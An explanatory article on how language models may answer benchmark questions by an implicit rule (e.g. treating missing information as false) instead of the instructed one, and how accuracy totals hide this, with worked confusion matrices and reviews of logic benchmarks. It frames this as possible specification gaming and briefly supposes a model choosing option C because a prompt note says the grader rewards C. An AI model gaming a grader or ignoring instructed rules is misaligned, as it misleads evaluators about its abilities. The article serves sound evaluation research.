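# Implicit answering rules and specification gaming in question answering benchmarks

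## What it means to answer by a rule other than the instructed one

A question answering benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Many benchmarks also include an instructed rule for choosing answers, such as replying "unknown" if the text does not settle the question. A model can score well without following this rule if another rule gives the same answers on most of the questions. When another rule describes the model's answers better than the instructed one does, it is the model's implicit rule. Answering by an implicit rule can look like specification gaming (meeting a measured objective in a way that defeats what its designer intended), but whether it counts depends on how one defines the term.

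Suppose a library record for a reader called Mara lists *Middlemarch*, *Dracula* and *The Time Machine* under "Loans". The record doesn't list *Frankenstein*, so anyone using it alone to answer whether Mara borrowed that book has to decide what the lack of an entry means.

Under the open-world rule the answer is "unknown", because Mara may have borrowed *Frankenstein* on a day when the clerk wrote nothing down. Under the closed-world rule the answer is "no". Under the locally closed rule the answer depends on whether the library has declared the list complete, which the titles don't show. Suppose the library has declared its list of loans complete but not its list of reservations, which appears further down the same page. Then Mara did not borrow *Frankenstein*, but whether she reserved it is unknown.

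### Three rules for missing information

All of these rules start by checking whether the source supports or contradicts a statement. A statement is supported if it appears in or follows from the source, and contradicted if its negation does. Under every rule, supported statements are true and contradicted statements are false. The rules differ only on statements that are neither supported nor contradicted.

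A statement can follow from the record without appearing in it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a system that answers questions about short sets of English facts and rules, counts a fact as supported if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true. Those conditions may themselves be conclusions of other rules. Suppose Mara's record also shows a late fee for *Carmilla*, and under the library's rules only a book's borrower can owe a late fee on it. Then "Mara borrowed *Carmilla*" has support, even though *Carmilla* is missing from the list of loans. Suppose also that nobody may borrow a reference book and that the atlas is one. Then the record contradicts "Mara borrowed the atlas" without stating that she didn't borrow it.

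| Question about Mara | Open-world | Closed-world | Locally closed (loans complete, reservations not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she borrow *Dracula*? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did she borrow *Carmilla*? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did she borrow the atlas? | no | no | no |
| Did she borrow *Frankenstein*? | unknown | no | no |
| Did she reserve *Frankenstein*? | unknown | no | unknown |

The questions about *Dracula*, *Carmilla* and the atlas are control questions, whose correct answers stay the same when the rule changes. Both *Frankenstein* questions are discriminating questions, meaning that at least two candidate rules give different answers to them. Neither separates all the candidate rules, though. The closed-world and locally closed rules give the same answer to the loan question, and the locally closed and open-world rules give the same answer to the reservation question.

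*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models obey a stated rule for missing information, turns the definitions into a fixed order of steps for the answer key. A program first derives everything it can from the facts and rules. If the results include the statement, the answer is true. If they don't, but the source explicitly negates the statement, the answer is false. If neither condition holds, the rule named in the prompt determines the answer. The benchmark excludes statements that are both derivable and explicitly negated, because deciding which side of a conflict wins is a separate problem.

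Under the closed-world rule, if the text does not say that Mara borrowed *Frankenstein*, then "she borrowed it" is false and "she did *not* borrow it" is true. Tafjord and colleagues score negated questions this way. A model that answers "false" to both statements is therefore following neither the closed-world rule nor the open-world one. Its rule is cruder, roughly "no matching sentence, so false".

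### Reiter's assumption and negation as failure

The closed-world rule is decades older than language models. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a technical report that became a chapter of the 1978 book *Logic and Data Bases*, named the open and closed world assumptions and worked out the consequences of the closed one. One of his examples is a table of who teaches whom. It covers four teachers, a, b, c and d, and shows only a and b teaching student B. Asked who does not teach B, most people would say c and d. Under ordinary logic the answer is nobody, because the absence of "c teaches B" from the table doesn't prove that c does not teach B. To get c and d from ordinary logic, someone would have to enter every negative fact, and negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones.

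Reiter's solution was to infer negative facts from what the database leaves out. Let K be the database, and let K ⊢ P mean that P is provable from K. Under the closed-world assumption, we add "not P" to the database for every simple positive statement P that K does not prove, then answer questions from the enlarged database. A simple statement here says that some property or relation holds of particular things, without using "and" or "or". Reiter acknowledged that the method "presumes total knowledge" of the subject. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* presents the same idea under that name, which is arguably better because it states what is being assumed.

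The closed-world assumption can also introduce a contradiction into a consistent source. Suppose a damaged entry shows only that Mara borrowed *Emma* or *Persuasion*. Neither loan can be proved on its own, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements are all Horn clauses, which include plain facts and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this one thing holds", so benchmarks that use only such statements avoid the problem.

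Negation as failure is the corresponding step in a computer program. Under the rule in *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978), a program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. To answer the *Frankenstein* question, such a program would search the loans, look for any rule that could establish a loan, such as the one about late fees, and check whether the record satisfies that rule's conditions. If all of these attempts fail, it concludes that Mara did not borrow the book. Reiter noted the close relation between his assumption and the negation operators of PLANNER and PROLOG, two programming languages in which "not" means "not provable". The two ideas differ slightly because the assumption covers everything that lacks a proof, whereas a program can infer "not P" only if its search ends, and some searches never do.

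### When each rule is reasonable

The standard example of the closed-world rule is a flight timetable. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter describes a traveller who looks for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none listed, and concludes that there is none. Airlines write their schedules for readers who will make this inference. But if the compiler of the schedule left out a Vancouver to Chicago flight because they did not know whether the airline flew that route, a reader would still conclude that it did not. Whether the rule is reasonable therefore depends on how people compiled the source, which a reader cannot check by looking at the entries.

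*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how to tell where a store of facts has gaps, adds company databases of employees and orders, university enrolment (nobody becomes a student without a formal sign-up) and membership of major sports leagues as cases where the closed-world rule works. It also shows the rule failing, using a small entry on Marie Curie that lists Poland as her only citizenship. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the rule gives "no", which happens to be right. It also gives "no" for France, which is wrong because she held French citizenship and the entry lacks it. The open-world rule avoids that mistake, but it can never give the answer "no" from a collection that holds only positive statements.

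A partial medical history calls for an open-world reading. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, explains that coded records mostly note the diseases doctors found and seldom the ones they looked for and ruled out, so a missing code may mean that the patient is healthy or that no doctor checked. In a study of 79,354 patients with type 2 diabetes, restricting the background data to two years of history cut the median number of medical encounters per patient from 22 to 4, and the recorded prevalence of several conditions fell. A closed-world reading of the shorter histories would make the same patients appear healthier, because it treats a missing code as the absence of disease.

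Most real sources are complete on some matters and incomplete on others, and the locally closed rule is designed for these. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists formal versions going back to Motro in 1989. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built one into a planning program for the UNIX operating system. The program kept one store for facts and another for notes about where those facts were complete. After listing every file in a directory, it added the file names to the first store and a note to the second that the list was complete. When asked about a file that was not in the first store, it answered "false" if a note in the second covered the case and "unknown" otherwise.

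A person can write such a note by hand. Razniewski and colleagues call it a completeness assertion. In their example, the list of Curie's advisees is declared complete, so one can conclude that she did not advise Louis de Broglie. One shortcut that needs no declaration is to assume that a source with at least one value for a property has them all. The survey reports that this often holds in practice, but it would fail on the Curie entry, where the one listed citizenship would rule out her French one.

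### Telling an implicit rule from other errors

An answering rule counts as implicit only if there is also an instructed one. If the prompt contains only Mara's record and the question, "no" is a reasonable guess at what the asker wants and doesn't depart from any instruction. The same answer does depart from the instructed rule when the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" wherever the record does not settle the question.

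The definition also concerns only a model's answers. Calling the closed-world rule, "missing means false", a model's implicit rule means claiming that it predicts the model's answers better than the instructed rule does. This can be true even if nothing inside the model corresponds to the rule, so a list of answers cannot show how the model arrives at them.

Suppose the prompt states the open-world rule and the model answers "no" about *Frankenstein*. This one answer shows very little, because different failures can produce it.

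A model may answer wrongly because it lacks a fact. For example, if the record lists *The Modern Prometheus*, a model that does not know this is the subtitle of *Frankenstein* will answer "unknown" where "yes" is correct, even though it has applied the open-world rule faithfully. Telling the model about the subtitle should fix this error, but teaching it more about books would not help if it treats every gap in the record as a "no".

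Misreading is harder to separate from answering by a different rule, especially when a model misjudges what a source covers rather than simply skipping a line. Suppose the instructed rule is the locally closed one and the record is complete only for the main branch. A model that takes the record to cover every branch will apply the right rule to a wrong premise and answer "no" about an unlisted loan from any branch. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, looked for this error with CROWN-QA, a benchmark on when a missing entry justifies a "no". They asked models from three families to write down the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and a final judgement. When the models went wrong, the error most often first appeared in the coverage field. This suggests misreading but does not prove it, because the models produced all three fields in one response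 and the coverage they stated may not have determined their answers.

A model that treats every source as complete, whatever its wording, is hard to distinguish from one that follows the closed-world rule, because both give the same answers unless the prompt states how complete the source is. If adding "this list is incomplete" changes the answer from "no" to "unknown", the model was misjudging sources, but if the answer stays "no", the closed-world rule is the better description.

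Random error is the easiest explanation to rule out, because one can ask the same question again. Belardinelli and colleagues ran their questions three times at temperature 0 and three more times at temperature 1 (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). In their tests of six DeepSeek V4, Mistral and Llama 4 models, the errors over missing information persisted at the higher setting, although Llama 4 Maverick made almost none at either setting. Repetition does not rule out misreading, because a model can misread a question the same way every time. The benchmark checks for misreading with control questions, whose answers are either derivable or explicitly negated. A model that answers those correctly can evidently read the facts and chain the rules together, so its mistakes elsewhere need another explanation.

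An implicit rule produces systematic errors that one can predict before running the test. A model that follows the closed-world rule when the prompt states the open-world one will wrongly answer "no" to questions about unlisted titles, whether the reader is Mara or anyone else, and will get everything else right. Its total score will barely drop if the test has few such questions. By contrast, errors from missing knowledge cluster around particular facts, and chance errors vary from run to run.

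Models can also answer by a different rule when no information is missing. If the scoring rule in a prompt deducts points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know", a model that always names an answer is following the rule "always guess". If the doors in the Monty Hall puzzle are made of glass and the contestant can see the car behind the door she has picked, a model that still advises her to switch is solving the familiar version instead of the one it was given. And if a prompt contains an instruction to choose the correct option and a note that the grader gives full marks for C, a model that picks C regardless of the question is answering by the rule "choose what is said to score best".

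## How a high total score can hide the wrong rule

How much a model's total score suffers from following the wrong rule depends on how many discriminating questions the test contains.

Accuracy, the most common total score, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Grouping the questions by their correct answer turns it into a weighted average:

accuracy = p(true) × r(true) + p(false) × r(false) + p(unknown) × r(unknown)

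Here p is the share of test questions that have a given correct answer, and r, the recall, is the share of those questions that the model gets right.

A model that applies the wrong rule without error gets every control question right and every discriminating question wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − d, where d is the share of discriminating questions. A model that follows the instructed rule but answers a share e of the questions incorrectly has an accuracy of 1 − e. The model with the wrong rule ranks higher whenever d is smaller than e.

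### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose a model has to judge 100 statements against a text, and the prompt states the open-world rule. The correct answer is "true" for 45 statements, "false" for 45 and "unknown" for 10. The ten "unknown" statements are plain positive statements, like "Mara borrowed *Frankenstein*", so the closed-world rule would make each one false.

Model A treats everything unsupported as false and otherwise makes no mistakes. Model B follows the instructed rule but gets a random tenth of the questions wrong. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each answer was given for each correct answer, looks like this for Model A:

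| Correct answer | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Answered "unknown" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true (45) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| false (45) | 0 | 45 | 0 | 100% |
| unknown (10) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A tenth of 45 is not a whole number, so the matrix for Model B is one plausible draw:

| Correct answer | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Answered "unknown" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
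| true (45) | 41 | 2 | 2 | 91% |
| false (45) | 2 | 40 | 3 | 89% |
| unknown (10) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Both models get 90 questions right. The formula gives 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90 for Model A and 0.41 + 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.90 for Model B. Someone who only asks about things the text settles should prefer Model A, which gets all of those right. But ten of its 55 "false" answers have no support in the text, and a user can't tell which ten from the answers alone.

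### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the recalls for each correct answer, so each of those answers counts equally no matter how many questions have it. Model A gets (100 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 66.7%, while Model B stays at 90%.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to sort 85 statements into coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and underdetermined. With the last three categories merged into "noncoherent", the model's accuracy was 82.4%. A model that always answered "noncoherent" would have scored 80%, because 68 of the 85 statements were noncoherent. Gemma's recall was 92.6% on the noncoherent statements but only 41.2% on the coherent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67.

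Macro-F1 also accounts for precision, which is how often a model is right when it gives a particular answer. Model A answers "false" 55 times and is right 45 of those times, a precision of 81.8%. The F1 score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all possible answers.

Model A's F1 scores are 100% for "true", 90% for "false" and 0% for "unknown", an average of 63.3%. Model A never answers "unknown", so its precision for that answer is undefined and the F1 score is set to zero by convention. Model B's scores are 93.2%, 90.9% and 75.0%, an average of 86.4%. Its score for "unknown" is the lowest because five of its fourteen "unknown" answers are wrong, which is a lot when "unknown" is the correct answer to only ten questions.

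### Changing the mix or the instruction

Now suppose a third of the questions are unknown, a third true and a third false. The two models behave as before, with Model B's errors spread evenly.

| Measure | Model A, 10% unknown | Model B, 10% unknown | Model A, a third unknown | Model B, a third unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 66.7% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 90% | 66.7% | 90% |
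| Macro-F1 | 63.3% | 86.4% | 55.6% | 90% |

Model A's accuracy falls by more than 23 points although the model has not changed. Its macro-F1 also falls, because more of its "false" answers are now wrong. Only balanced accuracy stays the same, so it is the best of the three for comparing tests with different mixes.

The larger share of unknown questions also makes a high total more informative. On the first test, a model that scores 90% could have any recall on "unknown" from 0% to 100%. On the second, a model with the same score must have got at least 70% of the unknown questions right, even if all its errors were on them.

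Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female. Its overall accuracy was 90%, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on faces with lighter skin would have raised the score without improving the program.

This matters to anyone using a benchmark score to predict performance elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the larger population of similar questions. If half of the questions in some real use have no answer in the text, and each model's recall on each type of question stays the same, Model A will be right 50% of the time and Model B 90%, a difference that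 can't be predicted from their benchmark totals, which are both 90%.

Changing the instruction has an even larger effect. If the prompt states the closed-world rule instead, the correct answer to all ten unknown questions becomes "false", and Model A scores 100% even though its answers don't depend on the instruction. So a perfect score under one rule doesn't show that a model would follow another. Belardinelli and colleagues include a fixed-rule baseline that gets 70% of the ClosureBench questions right but has a switch accuracy of 0% on the scenarios where the rule affects the answer.

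Real models can also reach the same total with opposite errors. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave five older models logic questions, half of which had "unknown" as the correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 50.00% under two different prompts. With worked examples in the prompt, it got 99.38% of the true and false questions right and 0.63% of the unknown ones. With a prompt that suggested an answer, it got none of the true and false questions right and all of the unknown ones. The 99.38% looks suspiciously high, since the model got only 21.47% on the same kind of question with a plain prompt, and it would need checking before anyone relied on it.

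GPT-4o shows a milder version of the pattern. Its totals under those two prompts were 56.12% and 56.92%, but its recall on "unknown" was 31.50% with the examples and 93.24% with the suggestion. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding examples to the plain prompt raised the total by less than three points, but recall on the true and false questions rose from 36.99% to 88.23% and recall on "unknown" fell from 66.62% to 18.31%. Ling and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent gain from examples is a shift in which answers a model favours.

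### What a breakdown leaves open

A model may have low recall on "unknown" because it follows the closed-world rule or because it fails to notice that support is missing.

Suppose Model C has this second problem. It gets all 90 true and false questions right, but when the text doesn't settle a statement, it picks "true" or "false" more or less at random, five times each. Its accuracy is 90% and its balanced accuracy is 66.7%, the same as Model A's. Its macro-F1 is also almost identical, at 63.2% against 63.3%. The two models differ only in the bottom row of the confusion matrix, where Model A has ten "false" answers and Model C has five "true" and five "false". This is why a per-outcome breakdown has to include the answers given as well as the recall for each correct answer.

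Lee's study shows why it helps to examine the direction of errors as well as the total score. Gemma 3 4B labelled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, although only 32 were. It labelled 31 of those 32 correctly, but it also applied the label to 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Chance errors would not concentrate on one label like this. The pattern doesn't explain why the model overuses "paradox", and the study provides little evidence on that question because it tested one small model with one prompt template.

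As a further check, the models can be given a closed-world instruction, under which Model A should get all ten of the formerly unknown questions right and Model C about five. But a model that wrongly identifies a contradiction in the text every time would answer "false" under both rules, just like Model A. Distinguishing those two would also require asking them which sentence contradicts the statement.

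Small numbers of questions also make recall estimates imprecise. At the 95% confidence level, Model B's nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true recall from about 55% to nearly 100%, and Model A's zero out of ten is compatible with a recall as high as 31%. Burnell and colleagues warn that splitting results into small groups can produce patterns that are artifacts of the data. They recommend using many varied questions and choosing the groups in advance where possible. Grouping by correct answer sets the groups in advance, but a test with ten unknown questions doesn't have the many varied questions they recommend.

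### The case for publishing more than a total

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break results down by any feature they know or suspect affects performance, and to release the result for every question. Without those results, outsiders have to trust the reported score or pay to run the whole evaluation again. The paper's examples include an image classifier that seemed to recognise ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source.

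*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) extends the argument to language models, with an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to individual questions. One analysis covers a task meant to measure deduction, taken from the bAbI set of simple reading tests. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped questions by which models got them right. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on which animal was the answer. But all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. So the models' results apparently differ partly because of which animal each model tends to name. A total score hides this preference for certain answers in the same way that it hides a rule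 about missing information.

The same paper recommends checking whether models that answer each question correctly also tend to do well on the rest of the test. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak ones pass, the question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. This check is sensible, but it could backfire if most of the high scorers on a test are like Model A. They would get the unknown questions wrong, making those questions look defective, and a curator who removed them would delete the only evidence of the wrong rule. The paper asks for further scrutiny of such questions, which would have to include examining the models' answers.

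Current practice falls far short of this. VentureBeat's *Researchers find inconsistent benchmarking across 3867 AI research papers* describes an older survey that found only one performance measure for 77.2% of the benchmark datasets. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

A more recent review suggests that the problem persists. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with the answer key, while only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend an error analysis that checks whether failures come from something other than the ability under test. For a benchmark with an instructed rule, such an analysis should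 find patterns like Model A's row of ten "false" answers.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Every result had a score, but the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. They propose a format that traces each score to part of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test. This is more informative than a total, but a breakdown by subject would not reveal Model A's wrong rule. If its test covered ten subjects with one unknown question in each, it would score 90% on every subject.

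Error bars would not help either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for a summary statistic with a measure of its uncertainty. That helps readers judge whether two scores really differ, but Models A and B would both score 90% with a standard error of 3 points.

Anyone could build the confusion matrix from results for individual questions, but these results are often missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks, uses average scores because question-level data was unavailable for many of them. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues try to fix this with a shared format and a public database. An optional file holds the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score for each question.

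When they reran some public evaluations and compared the results question by question, they found that the official records for the Pythia model on one reasoning benchmark contained only empty answers, all scored zero. In the rerun, the model gave answers and scored low but above zero. Without the outputs, a fault in how someone had run the model would have looked like a lack of ability.

Consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed on 31 March 2026.

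One objection to releasing everything is that published questions and answers can more easily end up in training data. Another is that someone has to clean, convert and store the files. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can use published questions to filter their training data, that evaluators can delay a release or restrict access, and that the responses already exist once an evaluation has run. Burnell and colleagues also mention the labour of annotating each question and the space that detailed results take up in a paper. These objections are much weaker against a per-outcome breakdown. The answer key already contains the annotation, and for a test with three possible answers the whole breakdown is nine counts, which don't reveal any of the questions.

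## Logic questions answered true, false or unknown

Wrong answering rules are easier to look for in logic datasets, because a program can work out the correct answer under each rule. For this reason, ProofWriter's questions come in two versions, one with a closed-world answer key and one with an open-world key. Tafjord and colleagues made both from RuleTaker, an older collection of program-generated reasoning questions in simple English. Each version has five sets of 100,000 questions, which differ in how many reasoning steps the questions can need, from none to five.

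### One question with two correct answers

The facts and rules below are adapted from an example in the ProofWriter paper. Suppose they are all that the model gets:

- Erin is young. Charlie is big and blue. Dave is white.
- Anyone who is young and not kind is big.
- Anyone who is blue is kind.
- Anyone who is kind is young.
- Anyone who is big and young is quiet.

| Statement | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
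|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | true | true |
| Dave is quiet | false | unknown |
| Dave is not quiet | true | unknown |
| Erin is quiet | true | unknown |

Charlie is blue, so he is kind and therefore young, and because he is also big, he is quiet. This conclusion needs no assumption about missing facts, so the statement about him is a control question. Nothing shows whether Dave is quiet, so the two answer keys give different answers about him.

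Nothing shows that Erin is kind, so the closed-world rule treats her as not kind. Because she is young and not kind, it follows that she is big, and therefore quiet. Under the open-world rule, this chain fails at the first step because whether she is kind is unknown. The closed-world rule can therefore turn an "unknown" into a "true" as well as a "false", so counting only the wrong "false" answers misses part of its effect.

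Tafjord and colleagues trained their models on these questions. The input contained the question, the facts and the rules, but no statement of how to treat missing information, so a model had to learn that from the answers in its training data. A high score on one version therefore shows that the model learned how that version treats missing information, not that it would follow an instruction on how to treat it.

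FOLIO is a smaller dataset that people wrote and checked. It pairs short stories with translations into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "some" and "not". It has only an open-world key. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling and colleagues count about 470 "unknown" answers among FOLIO's 1,430 questions, and 100 among the 1,100 in FLD, a set of deduction problems that a program generates from logical templates. A model that got every true and false question right but never answered "unknown" would score about 67% on FOLIO and 91% on FLD.

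### Evaluations that leave out "unknown"

Several later studies used these datasets but removed the "unknown" questions. That same model would score 100% on the remaining questions, so the test can't detect over-closure.

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) used the open-world version and dropped the "unknown" questions for a practical reason. Their system makes a language model reason in small steps, first selecting some relevant facts and then drawing one conclusion from them. To show the model how to do this, they needed examples of reasoning that end in either the statement or its negation. An "unknown" answer has no such ending. The only way to justify it is to list everything that follows from the facts and find neither the statement nor its negation. The closed-world version was even less suitable, because only its "true" answers come with reasoning of this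 kind. Dropping the "unknown" questions is reasonable for a study of how models build proofs, and they named unanswerable questions as future work.

However, leaving out the "unknown" questions hid a flaw in the scoring. Creswell and colleagues describe marking a statement as true if one of the system's conclusions matched it and as false otherwise, which applies a closed-world assumption to an open-world test. A run that derived nothing useful would count as answering "false", and would be marked correct if the right answer was "false". The same procedure would have got every "unknown" question wrong if those questions had been kept.

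In a follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) again treated ProofWriter as a set of true-or-false questions, so every question had a definite answer and "unknown" was never correct. Their system, built from language models with 7 billion parameters, could still return "unknown", but only to abstain when it had not reached an answer within a fixed number of steps. When they excluded those cases, accuracy on the rest was nearly perfect, which is useful to someone deciding when to trust the system.

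The practice continues with current models. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled five chains of reasoning from a model, found the steps the chains shared and built a new chain from them. They tested GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 500 questions from FLD and 500 from open-world ProofWriter, with equal numbers of proved and disproved statements. On ProofWriter, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 84.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 96.2% with their method, and Gemini's rose from 61.0% to 86.6%.

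The paper explains that it left out "unknown" to judge the method on whether it reaches the right decision. With an undecidable class, the method's failures would get mixed up with questions that have no answer. This is a fair concern when results are reported as a single total, where an "unknown" could mean either thing. But the answer key already separates the two cases, so breaking the results down by outcome would have solved the problem without removing any questions.

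The missing class matters more for this method than for most because, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between chains can amplify an error that most of them share. If a model treats every gap in the information as a "no", most of its chains will probably do the same, and the method would keep the mistake. We can't tell from the 96.2% whether this happens.

Gemini's macro-F1 with ordinary reasoning was 0.55, clearly below its accuracy of 61.0%. A gap like this appears when a model favours one answer, which suggests that Gemini did so. If that answer was "disproved", Gemini may have been treating failed proofs as disproofs, but this explanation is wrong if it favoured "proved". A table of its answers would show which one it favoured, which can't be determined from the two summary figures.

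### Asking about a statement and its negation

Another check compares a model's answers to a statement and its negation. If "Dave is quiet" is true, then "Dave is not quiet" is false, and vice versa. If one is unknown, so is the other. If a model's answers break this pattern, we know it has made a mistake even without an answer key.

| Rule the model follows | "Dave is quiet" | "Dave is not quiet" |
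|---|---|---|
| Open-world | unknown | unknown |
| Closed-world | false | true |
| "No matching sentence, so false" | false | false |

Only the bottom row breaks the pattern. The closed-world pair, "false" and then "true", is also correct when the text contradicts a statement, so it looks consistent. The negation test alone can therefore catch the crude rule, but to catch the closed-world rule we also need to know that the text leaves the statement open.

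*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to correct answers. Its method asks a model about a statement and its negation separately, and accepts the answers if both are definite and consistent with each other. If either is "unknown", a second prompt asks the model to look again and to keep "unknown" only if it can name a missing fact. If only one answer is then definite, it decides both. If both are still "unknown", the method asks the model, yes or no, whether the premises imply the statement and whether they imply its negation. A single "yes" settles the answer, and any other result leaves it as "unknown".

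The remaining pairs are definite answers that clash, such as "false" and "false". Another prompt asks the model which of the two answers to keep, so the result is always "true" or "false". Both are wrong for Dave. The method also fails on the closed-world pair, because it accepts that pair at the first step. The procedure therefore can't repair over-closure, and it was designed for a different problem.

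### Hesitation and real gaps

Huang and colleagues wanted to fix models that answer "unknown" too often. They distinguish a correct "unknown", given when the premises support neither side, from an "epistemic unknown", which comes from the model's uncertainty even though the premises settle the question.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 204 FOLIO questions, presented as logical formulas instead of English stories. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they were instructed to use "unknown" only when the premises left both true and false possible. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, for 135 questions that the premises settle and 69 that they don't.

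| Model and method | Settled: correct | Settled: "unknown" | Settled: opposite answer | Open: "unknown" | Open: "true" | Open: "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one call | 69 | 56 | 10 | 61 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, with the method | 78 | 49 | 8 | 61 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | 30 | 98 | 7 | 56 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the method | 52 | 72 | 11 | 48 | 13 | 8 |

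These results are nearly the opposite of what a closed-world rule would produce. With one call, the two models answered "false" to only five and four of the 69 open questions, but they answered "unknown" to 56 and 98 of the 135 settled ones, even though the prompt discouraged that answer.

The method raised accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude. GPT-5.2 did no worse on the open questions. Claude got 22 more of the settled questions right and eight fewer of the open ones, so part of its gain came from answering true or false more readily, whether or not the question was settled. The method averaged between four and five calls per question. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the same question that many times and taking the most common answer. They also warn that a prompt that allows written reasoning could change the starting scores.

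The distinction is also limited, because hesitation can be identified only on settled questions, where "unknown" is wrong. A model that answers "unknown" to an open question out of hesitation is still marked correct. Claude's 81% recall on "unknown" is weak evidence that it recognizes open questions, because it also gave this answer to 73% of the settled ones.

Asking the model for the missing fact would help. Tafjord and colleagues included a task like this in ProofWriter, in which the model has to find one additional fact that would make an unproved statement true. For "Erin is quiet", either "Erin is big" or "Erin is not kind" would be enough. For "Dave is quiet", no single fact other than the statement itself is enough. A model that answers "unknown" about Erin and then names one of her two missing facts gives much better evidence that it identified what was missing than a model that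 only answers "unknown".

### Leaving out or rewording the options

The way a prompt presents the options also affects how often a model answers "unknown". In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling and colleagues used 1,240 questions from FLD and FOLIO. Their plain prompt explained that "true" means proved, "false" means disproved and "unknown" means the conclusion cannot be determined. They then tried leaving at least one correct option off the list, naming the options without explaining them, and having a language model rewrite the prompt.

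Each cell gives the recall on true and false questions, followed by the recall on "unknown" questions, in per cent.

| Model | Plain prompt | Option left out | No explanations | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21 / 76 | 61 / 8 | 23 / 50 | 9 / 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63 / 27 | 38 / 48 | 12 / 70 | 61 / 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 / 86 | 9 / 87 | 0.3 / 58 | 50 / 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 / 52 | 26 / 80 | 45 / 57 | 84 / 28 |
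| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37 / 67 | 31 / 60 | 19 / 62 | 0.5 / 70 |

The column without explanations is the most relevant to implicit rules, because removing the explanations removes most of the instructed rule. If models defaulted to "missing means false", recall on "unknown" should drop and recall on the other questions should not. GPT-4o did the reverse, and its recall on "unknown" rose from 27% to 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed. The other three models got worse on "unknown", but none got noticeably better on the rest.

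The other two changes had no consistent effect either. Leaving out an option almost eliminated correct "unknown" answers from GPT-3.5-turbo but made them much more common from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rewritten prompt more than doubled Claude's recall on true and false questions but reduced Gemini's to almost zero. No single result here is good evidence of a stable trait in a model.

The table also doesn't show which wrong answer replaced "unknown", because the study combines true and false questions. Ling and colleagues report that the models leaned towards "unknown" and "true" under the plain prompt, which counts against over-closure as the main explanation, at least for these five older models.

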